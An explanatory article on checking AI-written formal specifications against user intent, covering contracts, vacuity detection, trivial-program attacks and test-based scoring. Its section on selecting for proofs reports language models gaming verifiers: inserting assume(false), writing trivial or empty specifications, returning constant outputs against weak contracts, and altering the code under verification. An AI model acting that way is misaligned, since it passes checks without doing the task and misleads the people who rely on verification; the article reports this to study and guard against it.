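# Checking AI-written formal specifications against what the user meant

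## What makes a specification right, and why only the user can say

A formal specification states what a program may and may not do, in a language with an exact meaning. Unlike an ordinary requirements document, it lets a machine check whether the program complies. The most common kind, called a contract, covers a single function. It has a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. For a square-root function, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the square of the result equals the input to within some stated error.

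A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its contract on every permitted input, whereas testing runs the code on only a handful of inputs. Verifiers typically turn the question into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, which looks for values that would break the contract. If there are none, the proof succeeds. Dafny, F* and Verus are programming languages designed for this. A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one because the code may be wrong or the verifier may have missed a proof that exists. Programmers often have to supply the intermediate steps by hand.

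Few programs have formal specifications, because writing them is slow and takes training. Large language models can draft one from a plain-English request in seconds. Lahiri (2026), in a Microsoft Research position paper titled *Intent Formalization*, uses that term for this translation and asks researchers and industry to make it a priority. He argues that models now write code faster than people can review it, that many developers accept the code without reading it, and that a specification would at least give a machine something to check the code against. Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever tells a right output from a wrong one, and the main obstacle, Lahiri writes, is that the user is the only oracle for a specification.

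The obstacle matters because models often write the wrong specification. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, write specifications for two collections of programming exercises. They counted a specification as right if it accepted the known correct outputs and rejected wrong outputs from every deliberately broken program they tried. The first batch of attempts contained a right specification for 39 percent of the tasks in HumanEval+, the easier collection, and 13 percent in LiveCodeBench, which consists of competition problems. Larger models should do better, and these two had to write in SMT-LIB, a solver notation few people would choose to write by hand. But Dai, Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Richter and Wehrheim in which GPT-5 wrote contracts in Python,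 the setting most familiar to it. Of the contracts that raised no false alarm on a correct program, only 39.5 percent rejected every broken one.

### One request with several readings

Lahiri's position paper gives the example of a user who asks for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the answer is clearly [2,3]. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the answer could be [2] if the user wants to know which values the lists have in common, as when comparing two guest lists, or [2,2] if the user wants to match the lists item by item, as when matching two piles of coins.

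Each reading has its own postcondition. Write a and b for the two input lists, r for the result, and count(x, s) for the number of times x occurs in the list s. Then the two are:

```
each shared value once:   for every x, count(x, r) = min(1, count(x, a), count(x, b))
item by item:             for every x, count(x, r) = min(count(x, a), count(x, b))
```

The value 2 occurs twice in each input, so the first formula requires it once in the result and the second requires it twice. The formulas differ only by an extra "1", which is easy to overlook in a longer formula. In Lahiri's version, the user sees the answer [2,2] and rejects it, so the first formula is the right one.

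Even if the user had accepted [2,2], the request would still be ambiguous. A programmer might also read it as "keep everything in the first list that occurs somewhere in the second", which gives [2,2] on these two inputs, as item-by-item matching does. On [1,2,2] and [2,3], however, this reading keeps both 2s, while item-by-item matching keeps one.

### Too strong and too weak

Let the intended behaviour, I, be the set of all input-output pairs that the user would accept, and let S be the set of pairs that the specification admits. The specification is right when S and I are the same set. It is too strong if it rejects a pair in I, which the user would accept, and too weak if it admits a pair outside I, which the user would reject.

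A single input can have several outputs in the set I. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, works through the shared-elements task in Dafny and observes that for [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], both [4,5] and [5,4] are acceptable because the request does not mention order. A postcondition that also required ascending order would be too strong because it would reject [5,4].

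For a specification that is too weak, Lahiri had a real case. The model GPT-4 had written a Dafny postcondition for this task which required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. The first requirement runs in one direction only:

```
for every x:  x in r  ==>  (x in a and x in b)
```

The arrow means "if ... then", so the formula doesn't require a shared element to appear in the result, and the empty list satisfies it for any inputs. Replacing the one-way arrow with a two-way one (x is in r exactly when it is in both a and b) fixes this.

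A misread request tends to produce a specification that is both too strong and too weak. If the user wants each shared value once but the model writes the item-by-item formula, then on [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] the specification rejects [2], the result the user wants, and accepts [2,2] instead. Preconditions can also be wrong. One that required both lists to be non-empty would let the program do anything when either list is empty, though the user probably expects an empty result.

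Research papers use the words "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but different papers use them in opposite senses. Lahiri calls the GPT-4 postcondition above sound but incomplete, while Dai and colleagues would call it complete but unsound.

| Property of the specification | Lahiri | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts every right output (not too strong) | sound, or correct | complete |
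| It rejects every wrong output (not too weak) | complete | sound |

Both uses of "sound" make sense. Lahiri treats the specification as an alarm, which is sound if it never goes off without cause. Dai and colleagues treat it as a description and use "sound" as logicians do, to mean that everything it admits is true. The word also has a separate meaning for verifiers, where a sound verifier never reports a proof for code that violates its contract. The terms "too strong" and "too weak" avoid this confusion, as do "acceptance score", the share of known right outputs that a specification accepts, and "rejection score", the share of known wrong outputs or broken programs that it rejects.

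### What a proof of the code settles

Software engineers distinguished verification from validation long before language models. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, Boehm (1984) summarized verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" The longer definitions, which lecture slides in UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduce, describe validation as evaluating the finished software for compliance with its requirements, which doesn't cover the case where the requirements themselves are in doubt. Boehm's short question does cover it, as does the definition in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a report on Space Shuttle software, in which validation means showing that a system meets its operational goals.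 The same report remarks that practitioners no longer try to keep the two activities apart. Using a verifier separates them again, because the machine can do all of the verification but none of the validation.

Let P be the set of input-output pairs that a program produces. A successful proof establishes that P lies inside S, the set the specification allows. The user wants P to lie inside I, the set they intend to allow. The proof guarantees this if S lies inside I, meaning that the specification is not too weak. If it is too weak, the proof can succeed on a program that no user would want. For example, a function that ignores its inputs and always returns the empty list meets GPT-4's shared-elements postcondition, so a verifier would be correct to approve it. The weakest possible postcondition is "true", which every result satisfies.

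A specification whose only fault is that it is too strong does less harm of this kind, because any program that meets it also does what the user wants. However, the verifier rejects some good programs, and in bad cases no program can pass.

The worst case is when a single model writes both the code and the contract. If it takes the request to mean item-by-item matching, the code will return [2,2], the contract will require [2,2], and the proof will succeed. Misu and colleagues, who produced the Dafny specification above, worked in roughly this way. They had GPT-4 and other models write code and specification together, then kept the pairs for which the proof succeeded. As Lahiri pointed out, this filter lets an empty or mistaken specification pass as easily as a good one, so catching bad specifications depended on the researchers reading and labelling them by hand afterwards.

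According to Collofello's *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (1988), the software testing expert William Howden held in the 1980s that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proofs that one description of a product is equivalent to another. Claiming that the product is correct therefore also requires checking the formal description against what the user expects.

### Why no program can take the last step

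Lahiri argues in his 2024 paper that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because people express their intent informally, in natural language, whereas a specification is formal.

1. What the user wants is informal. It exists in the user's head and, at best partly, in ordinary words.
2. A program can compare only what someone has given it as data: formulas, code, examples, texts.
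3. So an automatic check compares the specification with some other record of what the user wants.
4. Such a record counts as evidence only so far as the user wrote it, approved it, or would approve it.

Dai and colleagues assume in their definitions that every request has a set I of intended input-output pairs behind it. They add that nobody can check a formula against this set automatically, because only the user knows it. Even the user may not fully know it. The set contains the pairs the user *would* accept, and a user who typed the shared-elements request may never have thought about repeated values. In that case, asking about them does more to create an intention than to uncover one. TiCoder, a tool from Lahiri's group that asks users to judge example outputs, allows for this by letting them answer "Undef" as well as yes or no.

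The second step is about missing information, not computing power. Some problems can't be solved by any algorithm even when the whole input is available, such as deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. Here, one of the two things to compare, what the user meant, is missing, and a faster solver does not supply it. A better language model will guess it correctly more often, which is very useful in practice, but anyone who wants to know how often the guesses are right still has to ask users.

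The third step has one partial exception. A specification that contradicts itself is wrong for any user who wants some output, because no output can satisfy it, and a solver can often detect the contradiction from the specification alone. That check doesn't help choose between [2] and [2,2], though, since both formulas are free of contradiction.

Automatic checks are still useful. When a specification and a test disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a machine can find thousands of these disagreements. But a check is only as reliable as the record it compares the specification with, so when a specification agrees with a test suite, it matters who wrote the tests. Users have the final say on whether [2,2] is acceptable, but they can still misread a line of Dafny that requires it.

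An older version of this idea appears in the epigraph to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a well-known attack on program verification by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis. In it, the logician J. Barkley Rosser asks how someone proposing an exact definition of logical correctness will show that it matches Rosser's own vague feeling for it. He adds that the mathematician should remember that "his intuition is the final authority". The paper predicts that verification will fail in its main purpose, but answering Rosser's question requires only that somebody consult the intuition.

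### Whether the request or the tests already settle it

One might object that the user has already put the request in writing, and that a specification is right if it matches that request.

Requests are often incomplete. Lahiri's other example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Applied to [1,2,3,2,4], this may mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. The second meaning was the intended one in the collection of exercises that includes the shared-elements task, but GPT-4 wrote a specification for the first. Longer descriptions have gaps too. Dai and colleagues discuss a HumanEval exercise that asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The description does not cover the case where the word to look for is empty. Of 30 specifications that Qwen3.6-Flash wrote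 for the exercise, 22 were usable. The largest group of these, 13, required the answer "true" in that case, and a group of two required "false". The exercise's reference solution returns "true", following the usual programming convention that an empty string occurs in every string. But a user who did not know the convention could reasonably expect "false", and the description does not show which kind of user wrote it.

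The objection is stronger where the request is explicit. Another HumanEval exercise asks for the largest position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is no such position. A competent reader can work out all or most of the intended behaviour from that request. But when Dai and colleagues sampled 30 specifications from the same model, only five were right, and the most common version, which appeared eight times, allowed the answer -1 on every list. Even a clear request has to be interpreted, and if a language model compares the English with the formula, its judgment is another interpretation, open to the same mistakes as the one it is checking.

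Tests seem to be a better stand-in for the user because they are exact. A test pairs an input with an expected output, so checking a specification against it requires no interpretation. Lahiri recommends using tests this way, provided the tests are good.

The shared-elements task shows how much hangs on that proviso. The Dafny version of the exercise comes with three tests:

```
[3,4,5,6]      and  [5,7,4,10]     give  [4,5]
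[1,2,3,4]      and  [5,4,3,7]      give  [3,4]
[11,12,14,13]  and  [17,15,14,13]  give  [13,14]
```

None of the six input lists contains a repeated value, so all three tests pass under both formulas, the one that includes each shared value once and the one that matches item by item. They also pass under the third reading, which keeps whatever in the first list occurs in the second. Whoever wrote the tests did not record a decision about repeats, and may not have made one. The tests are also stricter than the request, because each accepts only one array. A program that returned [5,4] for the first pair would fail, although Lahiri counts that answer as acceptable.

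Tests can also be wrong. Three specifications in the same collection failed Lahiri's checks, although Misu and colleagues had labelled them strong. They failed because the researchers had miscopied the tests from the Python originals. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. That error could be corrected without asking a user, since "cube" has one meaning and the answer is 125. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], no such word determines whether the second 2 belongs in the answer, so the only way to find out is to ask the user.

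## Logical checks on the specification alone

A solver can check the formula itself for some mistakes before anyone writes a test or asks the user a question. P(x) denotes the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) denotes the postcondition on x and an output y. Dafny and Verus mark preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`, and they combine multiple clauses of the same kind with "and".

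### Contradictions

A precondition can be so strict that no input meets it:

```
for every x:  not P(x)
```

Suppose a model wants to cover two cases of the shared-elements task, lists with something in them and empty lists, and writes one line for each. Here |a| is the length of a:

```
requires  |a| > 0 and |b| > 0
requires  |a| = 0 or |b| = 0
ensures   for every x:  x in r  <==>  (x in a and x in b)
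```

The first two lines contradict each other when joined by "and", so the contract permits no inputs. A contract constrains a program only on permitted inputs, so every program meets this one. The verifier will report an error only when someone writes code that calls the function, because no caller can satisfy the precondition.

The opposite fault is a postcondition that every output meets, such as "true". *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for both faults in contracts that language models wrote for Verus. It gives the verifier each formula to prove and counts the fault as established only if the proof succeeds, since a failed attempt doesn't show that the opposite holds. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which evaluates Java contracts, has the prover try both the claim and its negation, so its checks can also show that a claim is false. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds,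 the check stays undecided. Both proofs can succeed when a specification relies on helper functions whose contracts contradict each other, because a verifier can prove anything from a contradiction. For specifications that rely on helper functions with contracts, Spec-Harness therefore counts a check only when exactly one of the two proofs succeeds.

A contract can also permit an input and leave the program no acceptable output for it:

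```
there is an x with P(x) such that, for every y:  not Q(x, y)
```

This happens when a model forgets that two lists may have nothing in common:

```
requires  true
ensures   |r| > 0
ensures   for every x in r:  x in a and x in b
```

For the inputs [1] and [2], no output is acceptable, because the contract requires a non-empty result but rules out every element it could contain. A contract is realizable if some program could meet it, so this one is unrealizable. A solver that searches for a single acceptable pair of input and output won't detect this, because the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] with the result [2] are such a pair. The solver has to rule out every possible output for one input, which is usually much harder.

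*P³* (2026), a paper on writing programs and proofs together in the proof language Lean, avoids the hard formula by running an existing program. If the program's outputs on its own tests satisfy the specification, then at least those test inputs have an output that the specification accepts. Someone with a new request can't use this check because they have no such program yet.

Realizability is a stricter requirement for systems that keep running, because they must act before later inputs arrive. "Turn on the light exactly one second before someone presses the button" describes a possible sequence of events, but no controller can guarantee it.

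### Clauses that do no work

Let C be one clause of a postcondition and R the rest of it. The clause is redundant if

```
for every x, y:  (P(x) and R(x, y))  ==>  C(x, y)
```

Deleting C then changes nothing. Take a user who wants each shared value once, and this attempt:

```
requires  true
ensures   for every x:  x in r  <==>  (x in a and x in b)
ensures   for every x in both a and b:  count(x, r) >= 1
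```

The last line only requires each shared value to occur at least once, which the line above it already guarantees. To prevent repeats, as it seems intended to, it needs "=" instead of ">=". As written, the contract accepts [2], [2,2] and [2,2,2,2] for the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3].

A redundant clause is only a hint of an error, since people also add redundant clauses to make a specification easier to read. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a collection of requests and formal statements to measure how well models spot mismatches between the two. They added always-true clauses to some of the correct statements and still counted those statements as correct, which is right because the clauses didn't change the meaning.

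A redundant condition can also be inside a clause. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a requirement that, at some moment in the next ten seconds, either the speed exceeds 100 or it exceeds 80 within ten seconds of that moment. The condition on 100 adds nothing, because a speed above 100 is already above 80. To detect this, a solver replaces "speed > 100" with "false" and checks whether the original requirement implies the changed one. A solver that can compare numbers will find that it does. A tool that first replaces the two comparisons with the letters a and b loses the connection between them and misses the redundancy.

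### Properties that hold for an irrelevant reason

The trick of replacing a part and looking for a difference comes from model checking. A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a model of a system, often a chip design, to decide whether a property holds in all of them. When the property fails, the program prints a run that violates it. Kupferman and Vardi (2003) observe in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that most tools give no evidence when the property holds, even though a success can also hide an error in the system or the specification.

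Beer and colleagues had first published an efficient test for one such error in 1997, for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to more expressive ones. A property that holds in a system is vacuous if some part of it does not affect the verdict, so that it would still hold with anything else in that part's place. Consider the property that a grant follows every request:

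```
always (request  ==>  eventually grant)
```

Take a system that never receives a request, perhaps because a designer forgot to connect the wire.

1. The model checker tests the property. No request arrives, so none goes unanswered, and the property holds.
2. The vacuity test picks a part of the formula, here "grant", and replaces it with "false". Since "eventually false" never comes true, the new formula means that no request ever arrives.
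3. The model checker tests the new formula, which also holds.
4. Grants therefore had nothing to do with the first verdict, and the property holds vacuously.

In a system that does receive requests, the new formula fails in the third step, and the model checker prints a run that contains a request. The original property holds in that system, so the run also contains the grant that follows. This gives the designer an example of a request being granted, which the first test did not provide.

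The definition covers any replacement, but this test tried only "false". *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains why that can be enough. If a part occurs only once, making it true more often can only make the whole formula easier to satisfy or only make it harder, so it is enough to compare "true" and "false". Replacing "grant" with "true" makes the property easier to satisfy, so only "false" is worth trying. Each such part therefore takes about one extra run of the model checker. A part that occurs several times can have both effects at once. *LASA* (2025), a paper on generating hardware properties with language models, reproduces a theorem that the problem is then co-NP-complete for a widely used logic called CTL, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

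A contract can be vacuous without any system to run it in:

```
requires  |a| > 0 and |b| > 0
requires  no value occurs in both a and b
ensures   for every x:  (x in a and x in b)  ==>  x in r
```

Replace "x in r" with "false", and the last line means that no value occurs in both lists, which the precondition already guarantees. So the result plays no part, and any output will do. Both of Wang and colleagues' checks would miss this. The precondition is satisfiable, for instance by [1] and [2], and the postcondition taken alone is not always true, since it rejects the empty list for [1] and [1]. They deliberately test the postcondition without assuming the precondition, so that an impossible precondition doesn't set off both alarms. Finding the fault here takes the other version of the check, which does assume it:

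```
for every x, y:  P(x)  ==>  Q(x, y)
```

*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers. A person still has to decide which of its alarms point to real mistakes. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. They add that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check, so a user may wait a long time for a result of no interest. For example, a chip with one of its request lines deliberately switched off would trigger the alarm in the grant example even though the designer had made no mistake.

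### The trivial-program attack

A program can meet GPT-4's postcondition for the shared-elements task by always returning the empty list, yet the postcondition passes all the checks so far. Every input has an acceptable output, neither of the two clauses follows from the other, and both restrict the result. Lahiri reports that the researchers who labelled the postcondition by hand marked it as strong.

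The trivial-program attack catches it by searching for a program that ignores its input and meets the specification anyway:

```
there is a y such that, for every x:  P(x)  ==>  Q(x, y)
```

This formula resembles realizability with the quantifiers reversed. Realizability requires some acceptable output for each input, whereas this formula requires a single output that is acceptable for all inputs. A contract that satisfies this formula is too weak unless the user wants the same output for every input.

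Amster and colleagues use sorting as their example. A user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order:

```
for every i, j with 0 <= i < j < |r|:  r[i] <= r[j]
```

The formula compares pairs of positions. An empty list has no positions, so there is no pair to violate it, and a program that returns the empty list every time passes the verifier. Adding a clause defeats this program but lets in another:

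| The postcondition requires | A program that meets it | Its output for [3,1,2] |
|---|---|---|
| increasing order | returns the empty list | [] |
| also the same length as the input | returns that many zeros | [0,0,0] |
| also that every output element occurs in the input | repeats the first element | [3,3,3] |

The first of these programs ignores its input, but the second reads the input's length and the third reads one element, so a search limited to constant outputs would miss those two. A fourth clause, requiring every input element to occur in the output, rules out all three. The specification is still too weak, because it accepts [1,2,2] as the output for [1,1,2]. But a program that exploits this gap must first put the distinct values in order, which is most of the work of sorting, so the attack probably finds nothing. Requiring every value to occur equally often in the input and output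 closes the gap.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, where the task is to find the shortest list in a collection. A generated contract specifies the length of the result but doesn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1,2] and [3] it accepts [9]. No constant output has the right length for every collection, so the simplest form of the attack also fails against this contract.

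*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) uses a language model to carry out a broader version. It translates verified Dafny programs into Verus, for which few examples exist. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes the specification, code and proof in Verus and repairs them using the verifier's error messages. AlphaVerus adds translations that pass a final filter to a pool of examples and includes a sample of the pool in the model's prompt in the next round.

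The filter has three parts. Fixed rules reject trivial preconditions and statements that switch the verifier off. A language model compares the translation with the original. Then a separately prompted model, the "exploit model", receives only the specification and tries 32 times to write a simple program that meets it, such as one that returns an empty array. This catches mistakes such as an array specification that omits the length of the result. If any attempt passes the verifier, the system discards the translation and keeps the specification and the exploit as an example for later attacks. The final collection held 247 translated programs and 579 exploits.

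A simple program can also satisfy a good specification. If the user wants the larger of two numbers, the right program is one line long. An exploit model that looks for simplicity could therefore reject good specifications for easy tasks. A program that satisfies the specification while ignoring its input is much stronger evidence that the specification is bad.

### Why selecting for proofs favours weak specifications

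The filter matters because rewarding verification alone favours weak specifications. Suppose a model proves an exact contract in one attempt out of ten but succeeds every time with "true". If only proofs count, writing "true" gets ten times the reward on average, so training or selection will favour it even without any intent to cheat. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training models to write specifications for existing code, where the verifier accepts both accurate and empty specifications. It bases the reward on the share of wrong outputs that a verified specification rejects. The postcondition "true" rejects none, so it gets no reward on this measure.

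Aggarwal and colleagues ran AlphaVerus on 100 Dafny programs with all three parts of the filter removed. The number of apparent successes rose sharply, mostly because the model had begun to write `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. At first only one program contained the statement, but that program became an example for the next round, and soon the model was putting it in every program. When such statements were banned, subtler faults appeared: small gaps in the specifications, trivial specifications, and a rarer setting that allows infinite loops, so that a function could pass verification by never returning a result.

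The experiment shows that selecting for proofs alone goes wrong quickly, but it gives little evidence about the effect of the exploit model, because the rules and the comparison were removed along with it. The most common fault, `assume(false)`, bypasses the verifier rather than weakening the specification, and a text search finds it. Aggarwal and colleagues give examples of weakened specifications but don't report how many there were. They also didn't retrain the model, but "rewarded" a translation by adding it to the pool of examples.

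In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on the verifier's verdicts. The contracts were fixed, and any answer that altered one scored zero, so the model could exploit a weak contract but not create one. A proved program earned 1 point, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. On 265 tasks held back from training, the average score rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so at least 53 percent of the answers were proved by then. Tan then read the answers to five of these tasks. In one, about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model had learned to return 0, which is in effect the trivial-program attack. Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the gain came from contracts like this.

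Tan responded by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks for how well each contract matched its task, how much of the answer the contract gave away, and how hard the task was. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. In a new training run on these, the average on held-back tasks never exceeded 0.247. Some of the drop must be due to harder tasks, because the filter also removed easy ones.

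### A wrong reading that passes

Now suppose that a user wants each shared value once, as with the guest lists, and the model writes the item-by-item formula instead:

```
requires  true
ensures   for every x:
          count(x, r) = min(count(x, a), count(x, b))
```

Every input meets the precondition. Every pair of lists has an acceptable result, because a program can always put the required number of copies of each value into a list. The contract has only one clause, so no other clause implies it, and changing either count in it changes which results it accepts. A trivial program that always returns the same output fails the contract, because two empty lists require [] and two lists that are both [1] require [1]. But for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the contract still requires [2,2] and rejects the [2] that the user wants.

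The formula with the extra "1", which is right for this user, passes the same checks for the same reasons, so none of them can distinguish the two formulas.

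## Checking a specification against examples of right and wrong output

The formula with the extra "1" and the one without it give different results for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], so an example with a known answer can distinguish two specifications that no logical check can. If a postcondition is a plain comparison, it can be evaluated on the example while the program runs, and Endres and colleagues scored postconditions this way in mainstream programming languages. Dafny postconditions often can't run, because they may begin "for every integer x" and no loop can try every integer. In his 2024 paper, Lahiri therefore gives the example to the verifier and asks for a proof.

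### Testing by proof

The method uses a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. The triple `{P} code {Q}` means that if P holds before the code runs, Q holds when it finishes. For a test with input i and right output o, Lahiri writes:

```
{true}   x := i;  y := o    {Q(x, y)}
```

The code only sets the input to i and the output to o, and "true" means the verifier assumes nothing beforehand. The triple therefore holds exactly when the postcondition Q accepts the pair (i, o). A specification passes the acceptance check if the triple holds for every test.

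Next, the tool changes the right output into a wrong one, o':

```
{true}   x := i;  y := o'   {Q(x, y)}
```

The triple should not hold for an altered output. The rejection score is the fraction of altered outputs tried for which it fails. The postcondition "true" passes every acceptance check but gets a rejection score of 0.

In Dafny, the tool keeps a function's contract and replaces the body with a few lines that fix the inputs and assign the result. The verifier then checks this as an ordinary program. For the shared-elements task, GPT-4's postcondition allows an element in the output only if it is in both input lists, and it forbids repeats. With inputs [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], it accepts the correct output, [4,5], and rejects [6], because 6 is not in the second list. But it also accepts [4] and [5], which each omit a shared element, and its rejection score is 0.6. Changing "only if"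 to "if and only if" makes the postcondition reject [4] and [5] while still accepting [4,5].

The figure of 0.6 depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. For arrays, Lahiri describes two changes: dropping an element or inserting a random value at a random place. The tool makes up to five different altered outputs per test. Dropping an element from [4,5] can give only [4] or [5]. Inserting a value gives a list of three, which GPT-4's postcondition always rejects because only two different values are available. So with five altered outputs, the score on this test can't fall below 0.6, and if all five had been insertions, it would have been 1. The tool never tries the empty list, which lets a program that does nothing pass the verifier, because it removes only one element.

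Lahiri also considered comparing each specification with a trusted reference specification. A yes-or-no equivalence test would give zero to both "true" and a specification with one small gap, whereas the rejection score distinguishes them.

### Errors in the experts' labels

Lahiri tried the method on the Dafny collection of Misu and colleagues, which has 153 problems with specifications, some of them written by people. Each problem comes with three tests. At the time of writing, his tool could check 64 of the specifications. Misu and colleagues had read the specifications and labelled each one wrong, weak or strong, and the tool's scores mostly matched these labels. Specifications labelled wrong failed the acceptance check. With a few exceptions, strong specifications had rejection scores above 0.66 and weak ones had scores below it. One weak specification, for counting the substrings whose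 digits add up to their length, required only that the count not be negative.

The match is encouraging, but the 64 specifications are those the tool could process, and the only reason Lahiri gives for 0.66 is that it fits the labels. So 0.66 isn't a reliable pass mark for new specifications.

At least three specifications labeled "strong" were too weak. One was the shared-elements specification. Another, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for [1,4] it accepts 1,000 as well as the correct answer, 3. The third, for removing the elements of one array from another, required every element of the result to be in the first array and not in the second, which an empty array satisfies. This specification and the shared-elements one both use "only if" where the task needs "if and only if". All three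 postconditions are true of the right answer, which may be why experts took them for full descriptions.

Other mismatches came from the copying errors in the tests, such as the one that gave 25 as the cube of 5. Misu and colleagues had corrected some of these errors by the time Lahiri published, but one test still had 31 where the Python original had 32. So a disagreement between label and score could mean a bad label or a bad test, and Lahiri had to look at each case to find out which.

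### When the verifier can't decide

Many of the specifications that the tool could not check failed because the tool read the Dafny files with simple text patterns and misread some of them. Others failed because the verifier couldn't prove that a correct specification accepts a correct output. Verifiers handle general arguments well but can have more trouble with concrete examples.

One such specification counts the true values in an array with a recursive function that handles one element and then calls itself on the rest. Dafny needs to unfold this definition only once or twice for a general proof, but about ten times to compute the count for a particular ten-element array. A setting called "fuel" limits how many times Dafny can unfold it.

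Quantifiers cause similar trouble. A number above 1 is prime if no smaller number above 1 divides it, so confirming that 97 is prime means checking every number from 2 to 96. An ordinary program does this in an instant, but a solver picks only a few values to try. Programmers get round this by adding hints. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) found that 56 percent of their 110 Dafny programs needed hints of some kind, especially in the tests. In a test that 10 is not prime, for example, the hint is a line stating that 2 divides 10.

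A failed proof therefore means "unknown", which matters most for the rejection score because that score counts failed proofs as rejections. A verifier that never completed a proof would give every postcondition a perfect rejection score. To avoid this, Lahiri computes the score only for specifications that the verifier has already proved to accept all the right outputs. The triples for [4] and [4,5] differ only in one value, so he conjectures that a verifier able to handle one could usually handle the other. *Spec-Harness* doesn't need this conjecture because it counts only proved rejections and leaves undecided checks out of the score.

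*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores can mislead badly when software confuses "failed" with "unknown". GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Lean specifications for 189 tasks under four set-ups. The testing software recorded 185 passes and 469 specifications that did not pass. On inspection, 357 of the 469 results had errors from the testing software itself, and the other 112 gave too little evidence to call the specification wrong. For one task, sorting a list and removing its duplicates, the software recorded that the specification accepted none of 5 right outputs and rejected none of 15 wrong ones. But the specification explicitly forbids repeats, so it does reject [2,2,5], one of the wrong outputs. The software did not record this rejection because Lean had not found a way to evaluate the formula.

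Another option is to make specifications executable. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tries the verifier first. If the verifier can prove neither acceptance nor rejection, the tool compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it on the example. This requires that "for every" range only over a bounded set, such as the positions in a list, so that a loop can check each member. Verus already had a basic version of this compilation, which Agarwal and colleagues extended to sets, maps and conditions on several variables. They also dropped the proof that the compiled code matches the specification, because that proof could fail even when the code was correct. The restriction to bounded sets seems mild, since for at least 86 percent of their tasks, some model wrote an executable specification that passed every test.

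### Preconditions

Lahiri's triples start from "true" and test only the postcondition. Nair and colleagues wrote small contracts to show what this misses. The request is to take an integer x and return any larger integer y. The required inputs are -1, 0 and 1. For each, the right outputs are x+1 and x+2, and the wrong outputs are x and x-1.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
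|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | y > x | all | all | all |
| true | y >= x | all | half | all |
| true | y = x+1 | half | all | all |
| x > 0 | y > x | all | all | one third |
| false | y > x | all | all | none |

The contract in the last row has a precondition that no input satisfies, yet its postcondition has perfect scores. Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models write such preconditions.

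*Spec-Harness* tests preconditions too. Its main example is a Java function, changeCase, that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract, where r is the result:

```
requires  c >= 'A' and c <= 'z'
ensures   (c >= 'a' and c <= 'z')  ==>  (r >= 'A' and r <= 'Z')
```

The function meets the contract, and the verifier proves it. But the postcondition is too weak. For the input 'b', it accepts any capital letter instead of only 'B', and for 'B' it accepts any character at all. The precondition is too strong, because it rules out '+' and '~', which the function handles by returning them unchanged. The two repairs go in opposite directions, since the postcondition needs tightening and the precondition needs loosening. A single overall score can't tell the writer that, so *Spec-Harness* reports four:

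| Score | Examples used | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition acceptance | right outputs | the postcondition is wrong or too strong |
| Postcondition rejection | altered outputs | the postcondition is too weak |
| Precondition acceptance | inputs on which the function works | the precondition rules out too much |
| Precondition rejection | inputs on which the function fails | the precondition rules out too little |

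Functions that never fail, such as changeCase, have no score for precondition rejection. The postcondition tests take the precondition into account, because a contract doesn't restrict the output for inputs that its precondition excludes. An overly strict precondition therefore also lowers the postcondition's rejection score. Under this rule, the last contract in Nair and colleagues' table would reject no wrong outputs.

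*Spec-Harness* applied the scores to 14,934 contracts that a verifier had already approved. Six language models and two older tools had written them for existing Java functions, using several prompts. Only 35.6 percent of the contracts both accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Counting each condition separately, 65.2 percent met the first and 40.1 percent met the second. About a quarter scored zero on everything because they had no postcondition or because the model had changed the code to be verified. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, were old by 2026, so the result is better evidence of what verifiers let through than of what current models can write.

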